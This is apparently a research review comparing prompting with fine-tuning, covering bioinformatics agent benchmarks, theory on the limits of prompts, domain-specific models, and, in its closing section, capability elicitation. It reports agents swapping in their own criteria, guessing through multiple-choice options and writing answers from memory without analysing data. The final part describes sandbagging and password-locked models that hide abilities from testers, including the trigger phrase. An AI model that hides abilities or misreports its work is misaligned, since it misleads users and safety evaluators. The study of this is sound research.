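Fine-tuning helped more when StarCoder had 20 attempts at each function. With one of the prompts, the chance that at least one attempt was right rose from 2.5% to 17.5%. When the prompt contained only the description, the fine-tuned model reached 39.6% in 20 attempts, about the same as GPT-3.5 (40.1%) and above GPT-4 (31.9%). But both general-purpose models, without further training, beat it on the first attempt with every prompt in the table.

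GPT-4's score rose by 25 points when the prompt included the code that the function depended on and left out the rest, which had only lowered the score. People had helped to select that code by hand, so the prompt already contained some of a programmer's judgement.

### A paragraph or a protocol

A pipeline runs commands in sequence, so one bad command can ruin the result. If each of six steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole pipeline works 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

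In *Prompt-based bioinformatic pipeline generation for a multi-step metaviral workflow*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots for a six-step pipeline to identify the viruses in a mixed sample. The pipeline had to load the tools, trim the reads, assemble them into genomes, check the genomes and match them against a reference database. The test data came from 12 known viruses, so the researchers could run the commands and check the results.

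Researchers compared two ways of writing a request for a bioinformatics pipeline, as an ordinary paragraph and as a protocol that listed the inputs, outputs, tools and example commands for each step. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 usually failed to produce a complete working pipeline from the paragraph. With the protocol, nearly every step worked in 90–100% of runs. GPT-4.5 succeeded 80–90% of the time even with the paragraph, so some models need less of this structure.

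Ma and colleagues tested four prompts on the two hardest steps, assembly and matching, with 50 runs each: a bare request, one with a hint, one with an example command, and one with both. The hint for assembly was to use the program's setting for viral data. GPT-3.5 failed most often with the bare request but succeeded in every run when it had both the hint and the example. GPT-4 succeeded in 96–100% of runs when it had the example, with or without the hint.

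Matching was harder because it required building a database and looping over many files. Hints helped the weaker models most:

| Model | Bare request | With a hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-4, first version | 18% | 38% |
| GPT-4, second version | 18% | 24% |
| GPT-4, late-2023 preview | 84% | 74% |

With 50 runs per prompt, the changes in the last two rows could easily be chance.

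Including documentation in the prompt can supply knowledge that a model lacks. In a test of six virus-analysis tools released between 2021 and 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often made up command options for the newer tools. Both models succeeded almost every time when the prompt included each tool's public instructions. GPT-5 did well without the instructions, presumably because its training data was more recent.

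### Knowing the rule but miscopying the answer

Some errors remain even when the model knows the method. In *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning*, Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose models 104 exercises from Rosalind, a teaching website. GPT-5.2 solved 77% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 55% and GPT-4o 47%. GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of these, solved 57%, which suggests the test depends on more than bioinformatics knowledge.

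In one exercise, GPT-4o had to give the protein that a stretch of RNA encodes. Cells read RNA three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid. GPT-4o explained this correctly and listed the right amino acids in the right order. It then wrote the protein as MAAMAPRTIESTNIRG instead of MAMAPRTEINSTRING. A few lines of code would have avoided the mistake.

Reference text did not help with this kind of problem. When the researchers added passages from a bioinformatics textbook to the prompt, Claude's score fell from 55% to 53% and GPT-4o's from 50% to 46%. A textbook can explain how to align two sequences, but the model still has to do the alignment without making a mistake. Rewording the questions made no difference.

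Rajesh and colleagues also compared the models with Rosalind's users, whose success rates ranged from 25% to 91% depending on the exercise. The models tended to fail on the same exercises as the users. But the users included beginners as well as experts, so this is weak evidence of how the models compare with professional bioinformaticians.

Models do much better on such exercises when they have tools. In *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness in which several agents plan an analysis, search databases, run code and write a report. They tested four models on 400 sequence questions, some of which involved designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that laboratories use to copy a gene. The models averaged 41.7% when answering directly and 69.7% in the harness. GPT-5.5 gained the least, from 64.8% to 75.0%, because it could already solve many of the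 questions unaided.

### Database facts

Biological databases hold far more detail than a model is likely to remember, and their contents change with each release. Shao and colleagues tested the same kind of contrast on 86 questions about database records:

| Model | Answering directly | In the harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.8% | 37.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3.1% | 22.1% |
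| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 20.9% |

GPT-5.5 gained 29 points here, almost three times its gain on sequence questions. Yet even with access to databases, the agents got most answers wrong. Some runs timed out while downloading large files, and some could not reach the right version of a database. In others, the agent found the data but read the wrong field or divided by the wrong total.

### What skills added on BixBench

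BixBench, which the research organisation FutureHouse introduced in 2025, tests data analysis more directly. An agent receives files from a real study and answers questions that require calculation, such as how many genes pass a given test. Early specialised agents scored 30% to 42% on its 205 questions. Bioinfoysis scored 82.4% with the general-purpose model Kimi-K2.6, and the next-best system, GPT Rosalind, scored 75.1%.

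Bioinfoysis has 78 skills, 48 of them specific to bioinformatics. One of these guides an agent through checking a table of gene counts, matching it to the samples and fitting a statistical model. To see what each part contributed, Shao and colleagues removed parts of the system while keeping GPT-5.4 as the model:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 79.0% |
| Plan fixed at the start | 72.2% |
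| No bioinformatics skills | 60.0% |
| No stored record of earlier steps | 56.6% |
| No skills at all | 42.4% |

The apparent 37-point gain from the skills may be too high. The paper also reports that a different agent using GPT-5.4 scored 73.2% without any of Bioinfoysis's machinery, only 6 points below the full system. GPT-5.4 did much worse in Bioinfoysis with the skills removed than in that other agent, possibly because a harness built around skills works badly without them. The 73.2% comes from a separate evaluation, so the 6-point difference is only approximate.

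There may be little room left for improvement on this test. When Shao and colleagues checked the questions, they found that an agent's answer could differ from the official one without being wrong. Some questions have several reasonable interpretations, and some answers depend on unstated choices in the original analyst's code, such as excluding certain samples, which an agent cannot infer from the question.

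### Finished pipelines with different results

Completing a pipeline is easier than getting a dependable answer from it. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten common analyses, each with a short description of the goal. Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The model that graded them gave more weight to evidence that a step had run than to whether its numbers were right.

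The researchers then ran GPT-5.2 four times on most of the tasks and compared the items in its final results, such as genes or pathways. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across the two. The average across tasks was 0.43, the same as for two lists of 100 genes that share 60. Two tasks gave identical lists every time, while in two others the lists had almost nothing in common. Fa and colleagues suggest that the agent chose different settings and statistical methods from run to run. They expect that fixing the software versions and settings in advance would make results more stable, but they did not test this.

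Longer prompts could also hurt performance. Adding related but unnecessary text to the request lowered the share of completed steps by 28 percentage points on average. On three tasks, the agent kept restating the request and stopped before completing any step, although on another task it did much better with the added text. Each figure comes from a single run, so the average is uncertain.

The agent detected deliberately corrupted files in seven of the ten tasks, but in several of those tasks it continued the analysis anyway. In one task, it selected every file with a certain ending and so included a decoy genome from the wrong organism.

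### Whole studies with the method supplied

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the computational work of entire studies, asking them to recreate 138 outputs from 20 published papers using the raw data. One study examined how losing a gene affects the worm *C. elegans*. For this study, the agent had to analyse two kinds of RNA separately and then combine the results to find genes whose regulation had changed in both.

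Each prompt describes the computer and its software, the research question and the data, the method, and the exact format of every output file. The method section names the tools, settings, comparisons and filters that the original researchers used. Without that section, an agent might choose another valid method and lose marks because its numbers differed. BixBench3 therefore tests whether an agent can carry out an analysis that a scientist has designed, but doesn't test whether the agent could have designed it.

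The scoring compares each output with the published one. For a table of gene counts, the score is

score = F1 for rows × F1 for columns × concordance

The F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, fall if genes or samples are missing or if extra ones appear. Concordance measures how closely the agent's values y match the published values x:

concordance = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

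Concordance, unlike ordinary correlation, penalises errors of scale. If the published values are 1, 2 and 3 and the agent reports 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.36.

An output passes if it scores at least 0.8. The score is the product of three parts, so a table that scores 0.92 on each part gets 0.78 and fails. Koch and colleagues chose the threshold after experts rated 25 outputs from one model. The outputs that the experts thought had kept their main biological meaning scored 0.80 on average. Some of these must have scored below that average, so the benchmark probably fails some work that experts would accept.

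GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 13 models, with 48% of its outputs passing, averaged over the tasks. Kimi K3 followed with 47%, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 each reached 46%. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, largely because it didn't follow the required file formats in three tasks. In one, it used its own column names instead of those in the instructions, so the scoring program treated the columns as missing. If those three tasks are excluded for every model, Claude Opus 5 almost ties with GPT-5.6 Sol.

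Models did worst on tasks with large datasets. They averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data, 0.34 with 50 to 100, and 0.10 with more than 100. Each agent had a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 24 hours, so managing time and storage was part of the test. The large studies may also have been harder in other ways.

The effect of longer chains of analysis is less clear. Outputs three or more steps from the raw data passed 24% of the time, compared with 36% for those closer to it. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors may accumulate. But outputs one step from the raw data passed less often than those two steps away (30% versus 44%), so errors do not simply build up with each step. One possible reason is that a comparison between groups may be correct even when the underlying counts are slightly wrong.

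A model also reviewed the record of each attempt for signs of what went wrong. Among the lowest-scoring attempts, stopping early and repeating a failed command were each about twice as common as usual. These agents also more often failed to install the software, analysed only part of the data or invented values. They chose the wrong settings less often, probably because an agent has to get some way into an analysis before it can make that mistake. Describing the biology in more detail would not fix most of these problems.

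Using more compute did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest while using a moderate number of tokens. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the longest ran for the full 24 hours.

### Agents that substitute their own criteria

Scientists usually delegate an analysis one part at a time and look at each result before asking for the next. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) follows this pattern, with 97 tasks divided into 662 requests. It tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in three harnesses. Average scores, including partial credit, ranged from 0.43 for Grok 4.3 to 0.57 for Opus 5.

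In a second version, the agent was told when an answer had scored below 0.7 and could try again, up to three attempts in total. This raised average scores by 0.09 to 0.13, with Opus 5 reaching 0.67. Some of the gain came from guessing, as agents tended to work through the options on multiple-choice questions until one passed. Excluding these questions, the agents reached 0.7 on only 22–34% of requests within three attempts.

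The datasets were no larger than 8.4 gigabytes, so size cannot explain most of the failures. The most common failure was returning far too many or far too few results, often because the agent replaced the criterion in the request with its own. Some agents returned a fixed number of top genes for every group. Others tested only genes they had listed themselves instead of the whole dataset. Grok 4.3 often wrote answers from memory without analysing the data.

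Such a substitution can greatly lower the agent's score even when every reported result is correct. Suppose that 400 genes meet the criterion in the request and the agent returns the 50 strongest. All 50 are correct, but they are only 12.5% of the genes that qualify, so the F1 is 0.22. The agent already had the right criterion in its prompt, so an automatic check might help more than further instructions, as with coding agents' rules.

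GeneBench-Pro, another 2026 benchmark, tests the separate problem of choosing the analysis. Its 129 problems in genetics and medicine come with little guidance and data that may contain errors. According to Koch and colleagues, each problem requires 3 to 13 interdependent statistical decisions. GeneBench-Pro estimates that an unaided expert would need 10 to 40 hours per problem. Success on it would be better evidence of an analyst's judgement than success on BixBench3.

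### Clinical genomics with 105 skills

Written know-how may help most where experts follow detailed published rules. In SkillsBench, written skills halved the failures in natural science. Clinical genomics is similar. A geneticist who finds an unusual variant in a patient's DNA has to decide whether it causes disease. Professional guidelines set out how much weight to give to the variant's rarity in the population, laboratory experiments, inheritance within families and other evidence. This evidence is scattered across databases and papers.

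*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinGeX, an agent with 105 skills, of which 27 explain guidelines, 40 search databases and 38 carry out analyses. Clinicians and other specialists helped select the resources behind these skills. For each request, the software finds the relevant skills and any others they depend on. The agent then runs them and combines the evidence in a report.

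The researchers ran ClinGeX on the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4 and tested it on 223 cases published after the training cutoff of the models behind the rival systems. They also checked that no agent had looked up the answers in the source databases.

| Question | Cases | ClinGeX | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this variant cause disease? | 79 | 89.9% | 49.4% (OpenAI's DeepResearch) |
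| How strong is the link between this gene and a disease? | 66 | 53.0% | 35.5% (Biomni) |
| How does this variant affect treatment? | 78 | 72.3% | 52.3% (TxAgent) |
| Average of the three | 223 | 71.7% | 45.7% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the 45.7% to the strongest rival, but it matches the average of the best scores from three different systems. If it is that average, ClinGeX led every rival by at least as much as they say. ClinGeX also beat OpenBioLLM, a language model specialised for biomedicine, on every question. The systems used different models, tools and instructions, so these scores do not show how much the skills alone contributed.

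Nine experts rated reports from three of the systems without knowing which system had produced each one. They gave ClinGeX the top rating for overall acceptability in 67–89% of cases, depending on the question, compared with 18–44% for DeepResearch and Biomni.

A second study tested whether ClinGeX helped people. It involved 45 professionals with 3 to 10 years' experience and 135 cases based on real patients. Each person worked on some cases unaided, some with the DeepSeek chatbot and some with ClinGeX. The table shows how often an expert panel judged their conclusion substantially correct:

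| Kind of case | Unaided | With DeepSeek | With ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the evidence on a variant | 22.2% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| Rare disease | 28.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% |
| Cancer treatment | 31.1% | 20.0% | 64.4% |

ClinGeX's advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant for all three kinds of case. Each percentage comes from only 45 assessments, too few to show a clear effect from the chatbot. Both systems used general-purpose models from the same company, which suggests that skills and database access mattered more than having a capable model to talk to. Participants estimated that ClinGeX cut the median time for weighing evidence on a variant from 60 minutes to 15.

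The professionals made the final decision in this study, so the results do not show that ClinGeX could replace them. Even with its help, they reached the wrong conclusion in a third to half of cases.

During a month of trial use, 11 senior specialists sent feedback on 96 analyses of their choice and reported adopting ClinGeX's conclusion in full for 73% of them. In one case, a database entry cited a family as evidence that a variant caused disease. ClinGeX found that the family carried a different variant of the same gene, so the specialist did not count that evidence.

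<!-- Note for the editor: the brief asks for GeneGPT and GeneTuring and for current GeneBench-Pro scores. The researcher reached none of them. The database questions in the Bioinfoysis report stand in for GeneGPT and GeneTuring, and GeneBench-Pro appears only as Koch and colleagues describe it. -->

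## When is specialised training or data still needed?

Many agents in the bioinformatics tests failed even though the prompt fully described the method, so rewriting the prompt would probably not have helped. Some tasks may have no prompt that works. Theorists have tried to prove what prompts can and cannot make a model do, and engineers have compared prompting with training in fields where general-purpose models seem to know too little.

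### What a prompt changes inside the network

Today's language models are transformers, networks in which each token collects information from the tokens before it. A mechanism called attention sets how much it takes from each one. If Aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, and vⱼ is the information that token j offers, token i receives

tᵢ = Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + …

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out how adding something before the input affects this sum. They studied prefix tuning, a stronger relative of prompt tuning in which training chooses strings of numbers for every layer of the network. A prefix can do anything a text prompt in the same position can do, so the limits of prefixes also apply to prompts.

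If a prefix takes a share a of the token's attention and contributes information s, the token receives a·s + (1 − a)·tᵢ instead of tᵢ. For example, if three words in a question had 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention, a prefix that takes half of it leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same proportions as before. The prefix can push the result towards s, but it cannot change how much attention this layer gives to each word relative to the others, whereas fine-tuning can.

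Petrov and colleagues tested this with tiny transformers. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix tuning scored 0%. Another model had learned four tasks, but its input didn't indicate which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. With a suitable prefix, its accuracy on each task rose to between 90% and 98%.

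A prefix could also combine skills. With a prefix, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks could sort digits and then add one to each (93% accuracy), but it could not count how often each digit appeared (1%). In a smaller version of the model, LoRA taught counting with 92% accuracy while training exactly as many parameters as the prefix had, so the prefix's size alone does not explain its failure.

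The strict limit applies only within a single layer. A prefix changes the input to later layers, which indirectly affects what they attend to. Petrov and colleagues mostly studied toy problems and leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

### The prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion using probability. An ideal model trained on many tasks behaves as if it were working out which task it faces:

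P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(next token | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks in the model's training. A prompt is evidence that makes some tasks more probable, but a task that had zero probability in training stays at zero.

In experiments with coin flips, a model trained on coins with every possible bias learns to predict heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. Because its training already covered coins that land heads 20% of the time, a user could prepare it for such a coin with a prompt of 98 flips, 19 of them heads. It would then predict heads with probability 20/100, and one more head would raise this only to 21/101.

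Now suppose there are only two possible coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the right prediction is almost exactly 80%. The model predicts 11/12, or 92%, because its prediction still gives weight to coins with a stronger bias. No sequence of earlier flips can limit its predictions to those two coins. Fine-tuning could teach the models this, but even prompts made of numbers could not fully do so.

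A user could tell a large language model that there are only two coins. The small model cannot take that sentence as input, because its vocabulary is only heads and tails. This is one reason a limit on a small model may not apply to a large one. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know which tasks are new to a leading model, because nobody knows exactly which tasks its training covered.

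### Proofs that a prompt can do anything

Other theorists have proved results that seem to contradict these limits. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) show that a single transformer, with weights they designed by hand, can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program made of instructions such as "write 1", "move left" and "if this cell is 0, jump to instruction 7". The transformer runs the program by writing out every step as a chain of thought, which lets it keep track of where it is. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and allows reasoning of any length.

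Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, go further and use a one-layer network with random weights. With the right prompt, it can approximate any function whose output changes gradually with its input. The prompt consists of numbers instead of text, and it encodes n examples of the function's inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ. The network then averages the outputs, giving more weight to examples close to the new input x:

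estimate = Σ yᵢ·exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

Here h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The network contains no information about the function, so the prompt has to supply all of it. Complicated inputs require many examples. By the paper's formula for fairly smooth functions, halving the error takes about 4 times as many examples when the inputs vary in two dimensions, and 64 times as many when they vary in ten.

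These proofs are compatible with the failed sorting experiment because they concern models with different weights. Qiu and colleagues built a network that could already run any program, while the sorting model had learned only to sort. Petrov and colleagues later proved that, with some weights, a prefix can make a model compute any continuous function from one sequence to another. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes that result and notes that nobody had yet explored how well prompting works for discrete functions, such as those from one text to another.

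### Limits on text prompts

The number of possible text prompts also limits what prompting can do. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and the user types one token and the model replies with one. There are 10¹⁰ possible rules for which reply each input gets, but only ten one-token prompts. Prompts must be at least ten tokens long for there to be as many prompts as rules.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of argument by proving that no transformer can produce every possible set of answers to certain questions from text prompts of reasonable length. It also proves that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always succeeds. Optimisers such as GEPA can still find good prompts in practice, because the proof concerns the hardest cases.

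Another of their theorems is that a long enough prompt outweighs the question, so the model gives the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Yu and colleagues conclude that lengthening a prompt, unlike adding training data, does not keep improving results, and they recommend keeping a prompt's length in proportion to the answer's.

That advice fits poorly with Bertsch and colleagues' results, in which a thousand examples worked far better than ten even though most answers were short labels. The theorem does not show that ordinary prompts are long enough to cause trouble. If a 20-token question followed a 100,000-token prompt and every token got equal attention, the question would get 0.02% of the total. But a token's share is proportional to e raised to a relevance score, so if the question's tokens score 10 points higher than the rest, they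 get more than 80%.

The positive and negative results both fit the idea that prompting searches among the behaviours a model's weights already allow. A large model's weights allow far more behaviours than a digit sorter's, including following a written procedure step by step. Training is more likely to be needed when the model cannot perform one of the steps, or when it needs knowledge that is missing from its weights and too extensive to fit in a prompt.

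### Missing knowledge

Japan's technical standards for river and sediment control fill several volumes, and much of what construction engineers know is not public. Yasuno (2026), in *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs*, compared three ways of answering 100 questions about the standards. The first used a general-purpose Japanese model with 20 billion parameters. The second gave the same model retrieval from a hand-built graph of 200 items, such as dams and chapters, and the 268 links between them. The third used an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 715 questions and answers. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 3:

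| System | Average score | Full marks | Scores of 0 or 1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B model alone | 2.29 | 60% | 28% | 2,349 characters |
| 20B model with retrieval | 2.62 | 77% | 13% | 2,452 characters |
| 8B model, fine-tuned | 2.92 | 92% | 0% | 284 characters |

Yasuno concludes that fine-tuning put knowledge of the field into the smaller model's weights. However, the larger 20B model wrote the 715 training answers, working from one link in the graph at a time, so they can have contained little that was not already in that model or the graph.

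Fine-tuning may mainly have taught the small model what a good answer looks like. Almost 30% of the training questions were about which chapters the standards contain, and the grading scheme rewarded correct citations of standards and chapter numbers. Yasuno does not mention giving the grader any reference answers, so the grader may have been unable to tell a correct citation from a plausible but wrong one. On three questions with a single correct numerical answer each, such as a threshold for classifying landslides, the 20B model without any help beat the fine-tuned one.

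Retrieval was also limited to at most 2,000 characters from a small graph, and searching the full text of the standards might have found more. The study has no results for the 8B model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the training added.

The evidence for training is better in mobile networks, where engineers have left a large record of their expertise. Companies that want to correct the technical standards submit change requests explaining what is wrong and how to fix it. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected almost 190,000 of these requests in *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the standards, then on tasks made from the requests, and finally on preferences between answers.

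Training nearly tripled the model's score at explaining which weakness a revision was meant to fix. On the harder task of finding the weakness in the original text, the trained model beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Those general-purpose models had only a general instruction and no solved examples, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. With the same kind of prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini found the weakness within five attempts in more than 127 of 200 cases. Newer general-purpose models also tended to do better, so the trained model's lead may not have lasted.

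### Data unlike ordinary language

Specialist notation can be hard for a model trained mostly on prose. Chemists often write molecules as strings of characters called SMILES, in which CC(C)(C)C is the hydrocarbon neopentane. Adding one more (C) gives CC(C)(C)(C)C, which looks just as plausible but is impossible because one of its carbon atoms would need five bonds.

In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*, Malikussaid and Nuha (2025) first tested the general-purpose model Ministral-8B on 100 chemical tasks. They report rates of 39% for invalid notation, 42% for impossible structures and 68% for implausible reactions. These are rough figures from an early test with strict criteria.

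A reasoning model can make similar mistakes. In one early test, Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, had to make a molecule more soluble in water. It described the molecule as having an acid group and two methoxy groups, and proposed replacing one methoxy group with a piperazine. The SMILES string it wrote contained the piperazine but lacked the acid group and both methoxy groups. Malikussaid and Nuha present this answer as an example of transparent reasoning, without mentioning the mismatch.

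After fine-tuning, 97.4% of Magistral Small's output was chemically valid. The model learned to write correct notation more easily than to propose possible molecules, and it had the most difficulty proposing molecules a chemist could make. It still made mistakes about how atoms are arranged in space and sometimes invented references. Software can automatically check for errors in notation and bonds, so a general-purpose model with a checker might avoid some of them without fine-tuning.

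The case for specialist models is stronger in biology, where the data may contain no words. Researchers have trained ESM on protein sequences, Evo on DNA, and other models on measurements of gene activity in single cells. These models learn patterns from millions of examples, many of which nobody has described in writing. A prompt can include what scientists have published about a protein, but this may help little in predicting the effect of a mutation that nobody has studied. A general-purpose agent could still run the specialist model as a tool and interpret its output.

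### Large general-purpose models against small specialists

An early example from finance shows that a general model can outperform a specialised one. In March 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a roughly even mixture of financial and general text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month, later beat it on several public tests of financial language using only prompts. GPT-4 was also much stronger in general, so the result does not show that the financial data was useless.

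The Verilog study compared specialist models with their own base models and found that they performed about equally well. But a company may still have to choose between training a small model and prompting a large one, a choice examined in a study of university admissions.

Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, had 1,001 responses from applicants to healthcare courses, who had described what they would do in situations such as consoling a grieving friend. Experts had scored each response from 1 to 7 on qualities such as empathy. The researchers measured how well models agreed with them using quadratic weighted kappa:

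κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of responses that the expert scored i and the model scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

They developed their prompt on one interview question with the largest Llama 3.1 model. Agreement was 0.215 without examples and 0.363 with a low, a medium and a high-scoring example. It rose to 0.533 when one prompt tidied the transcript and nine others each scored a single quality. The table shows average agreement over four questions:

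| Model | Method | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Prompted | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Prompted | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 0.32 |
| ModernBERT | Fine-tuned | 0.31 |

All four prompted models beat the fine-tuned ones, but the prompted models were also much larger, so the study cannot show how much fine-tuning would have improved them. The gap between the best and worst prompted models was wider than the gap between GPT-5 and the best fine-tuned model.

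Huynh and colleagues blame the fine-tuned models' poor results mainly on the vague scoring guide, which had to cover every scenario. The small number of responses probably mattered too. For school essays, which have more detailed guides and thousands of scored examples, a fine-tuned model beat the prompted Llama 4 on one set (0.749 against 0.638) and almost tied with it on another (0.658 against 0.663). A fine-tuned 8B model also beat GPT-4o in statistics when its training questions closely resembled the test.

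### Cost, speed and privacy

A small specialist model may be worth having even if a larger model could match its answers. Yasuno's fine-tuning took less than half an hour on one consumer graphics card, not counting the work of building the graph. The finished model took up 4.9 gigabytes, compared with 15.8 for the 20B model, and answered in 14 seconds instead of 42.

The fine-tuned model finished sooner because its answers were shorter. It produced about 20 characters per second, compared with about 56 for the larger model, so the larger model might have finished first if it had been asked to be brief.

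Some government offices and construction sites cannot send questions to a commercial service. They need a model that runs on their own machines, but it doesn't have to be specialised. All three of Yasuno's systems ran locally. Privacy is a reason to fine-tune mainly when the available machines are too small to run a general-purpose model that does the job well.

Elaborate prompts cost more each time someone uses them. Scoring one interview response takes ten calls to a model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about 15 times as much as Llama 4 Maverick for the same agreement with experts. A fine-tuned model also needs continuing upkeep, because it doesn't include anything that changed after its training. The mobile network standards grew from about 59,000 pages to 196,000 over ten releases, and adding new pages to a search collection is easier than retraining a model on them. Retrieval also lets engineers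 check which rule an answer came from.

### Combining prompts and training

Prompting and training often fix the same problems, and their gains then do not simply add up. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) used language models to judge how innovative software updates were and how original the suggestions in product reviews were. Fine-tuning on expert labels gave the best results and evened out the differences between models. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped the untuned models slightly but had little effect on the fine-tuned ones. Similarly, fine-tuning for translation into Efik added little once the prompt contained hundreds of examples.

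The gains are more likely to add up when the prompt and the training do different jobs. In the interview study, the version of the 8B model trained separately on each quality reached an agreement of 0.170 on raw transcripts. Agreement rose to 0.316 when a prompted model first removed filler and noise from the transcripts, so that the trained model only had to score them.

In earlier work on chemistry, Malikussaid and Nuha combined fine-tuning with prompting. Refining the prompt and checking the output raised the share of usable molecules from 3% to 83% on a narrow set of tasks. But they had already partly fine-tuned the model, so prompting alone may not have been enough.

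### Which route suits which task

| Condition | Route it favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model already has the skills the task needs | Prompting | A prefix combined sorting and adding with 93% accuracy (Petrov and colleagues) |
| The model lacks a basic operation | Training | A small model learned to count with LoRA (92%) but not with a prefix (0%) (Petrov and colleagues) |
| There are few scored cases and only a vague guide | Prompting a large model | Agreement with experts was 0.62, against 0.32 for a small fine-tuned model (Huynh and colleagues) |
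| Experts have left a large record of similar cases | Training | An 8B model beat GPT-4o at finding weaknesses in network standards (Dong and colleagues) |
| The rules change, or users must be able to check the source | Retrieval | A 20B model improved from 2.29 to 2.62 without training (Yasuno) |
| The model must run on a small local machine | Fine-tuning a small model | A 4.9-gigabyte model scored 2.92 on routine questions (Yasuno) |

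<!-- Note for the editor: the researcher found no page for four items in the brief: GPT-4 against BloombergGPT, medically adapted models against their base models, general models against clinical products, and DNA, protein or cell models against general models. The BloombergGPT paragraph and the paragraph on ESM and Evo are general knowledge and need sources. The medical and clinical comparisons are missing. The researcher also did not reach the part of the chemistry study on how gains from prompting and tuning overlap, so the section uses Nowak and colleagues and the interview study for that point. -->

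## How can one tell whether a prompt has drawn out all a model can do?

A team that gets a low score from a prompted model may decide to train a specialist model, which wastes money if the problem was a poor prompt. The same mistake is much more serious for developers and governments that test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They might release a dangerous model because their prompts made it look harmless.

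### Having an ability and showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with the prompt in use. It possesses the ability if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

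One successful prompt can show that a model has an ability, but no number of failed prompts can show that it lacks one. The best score testers find is therefore only a lower bound on what the model could do with the best reasonable prompt, and the difference is the remaining elicitation gap. Testers cannot eliminate this gap by brute force, because finding the best text prompt is NP-hard.

Models sometimes perform below their ability by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to hide an ability from auditors, or a model could learn to behave differently during tests.

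### Password-locked models

To measure how much a technique leaves undiscovered, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by hiding abilities behind a password:

1. They collected good answers to a set of problems, mostly from a strong model, and poor answers to the same problems from a much weaker model.
2. They trained a model to give the good answers when the prompt contained the password and the poor ones when it contained no password or a wrong one. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"
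3. They tried to recover the good performance without using the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

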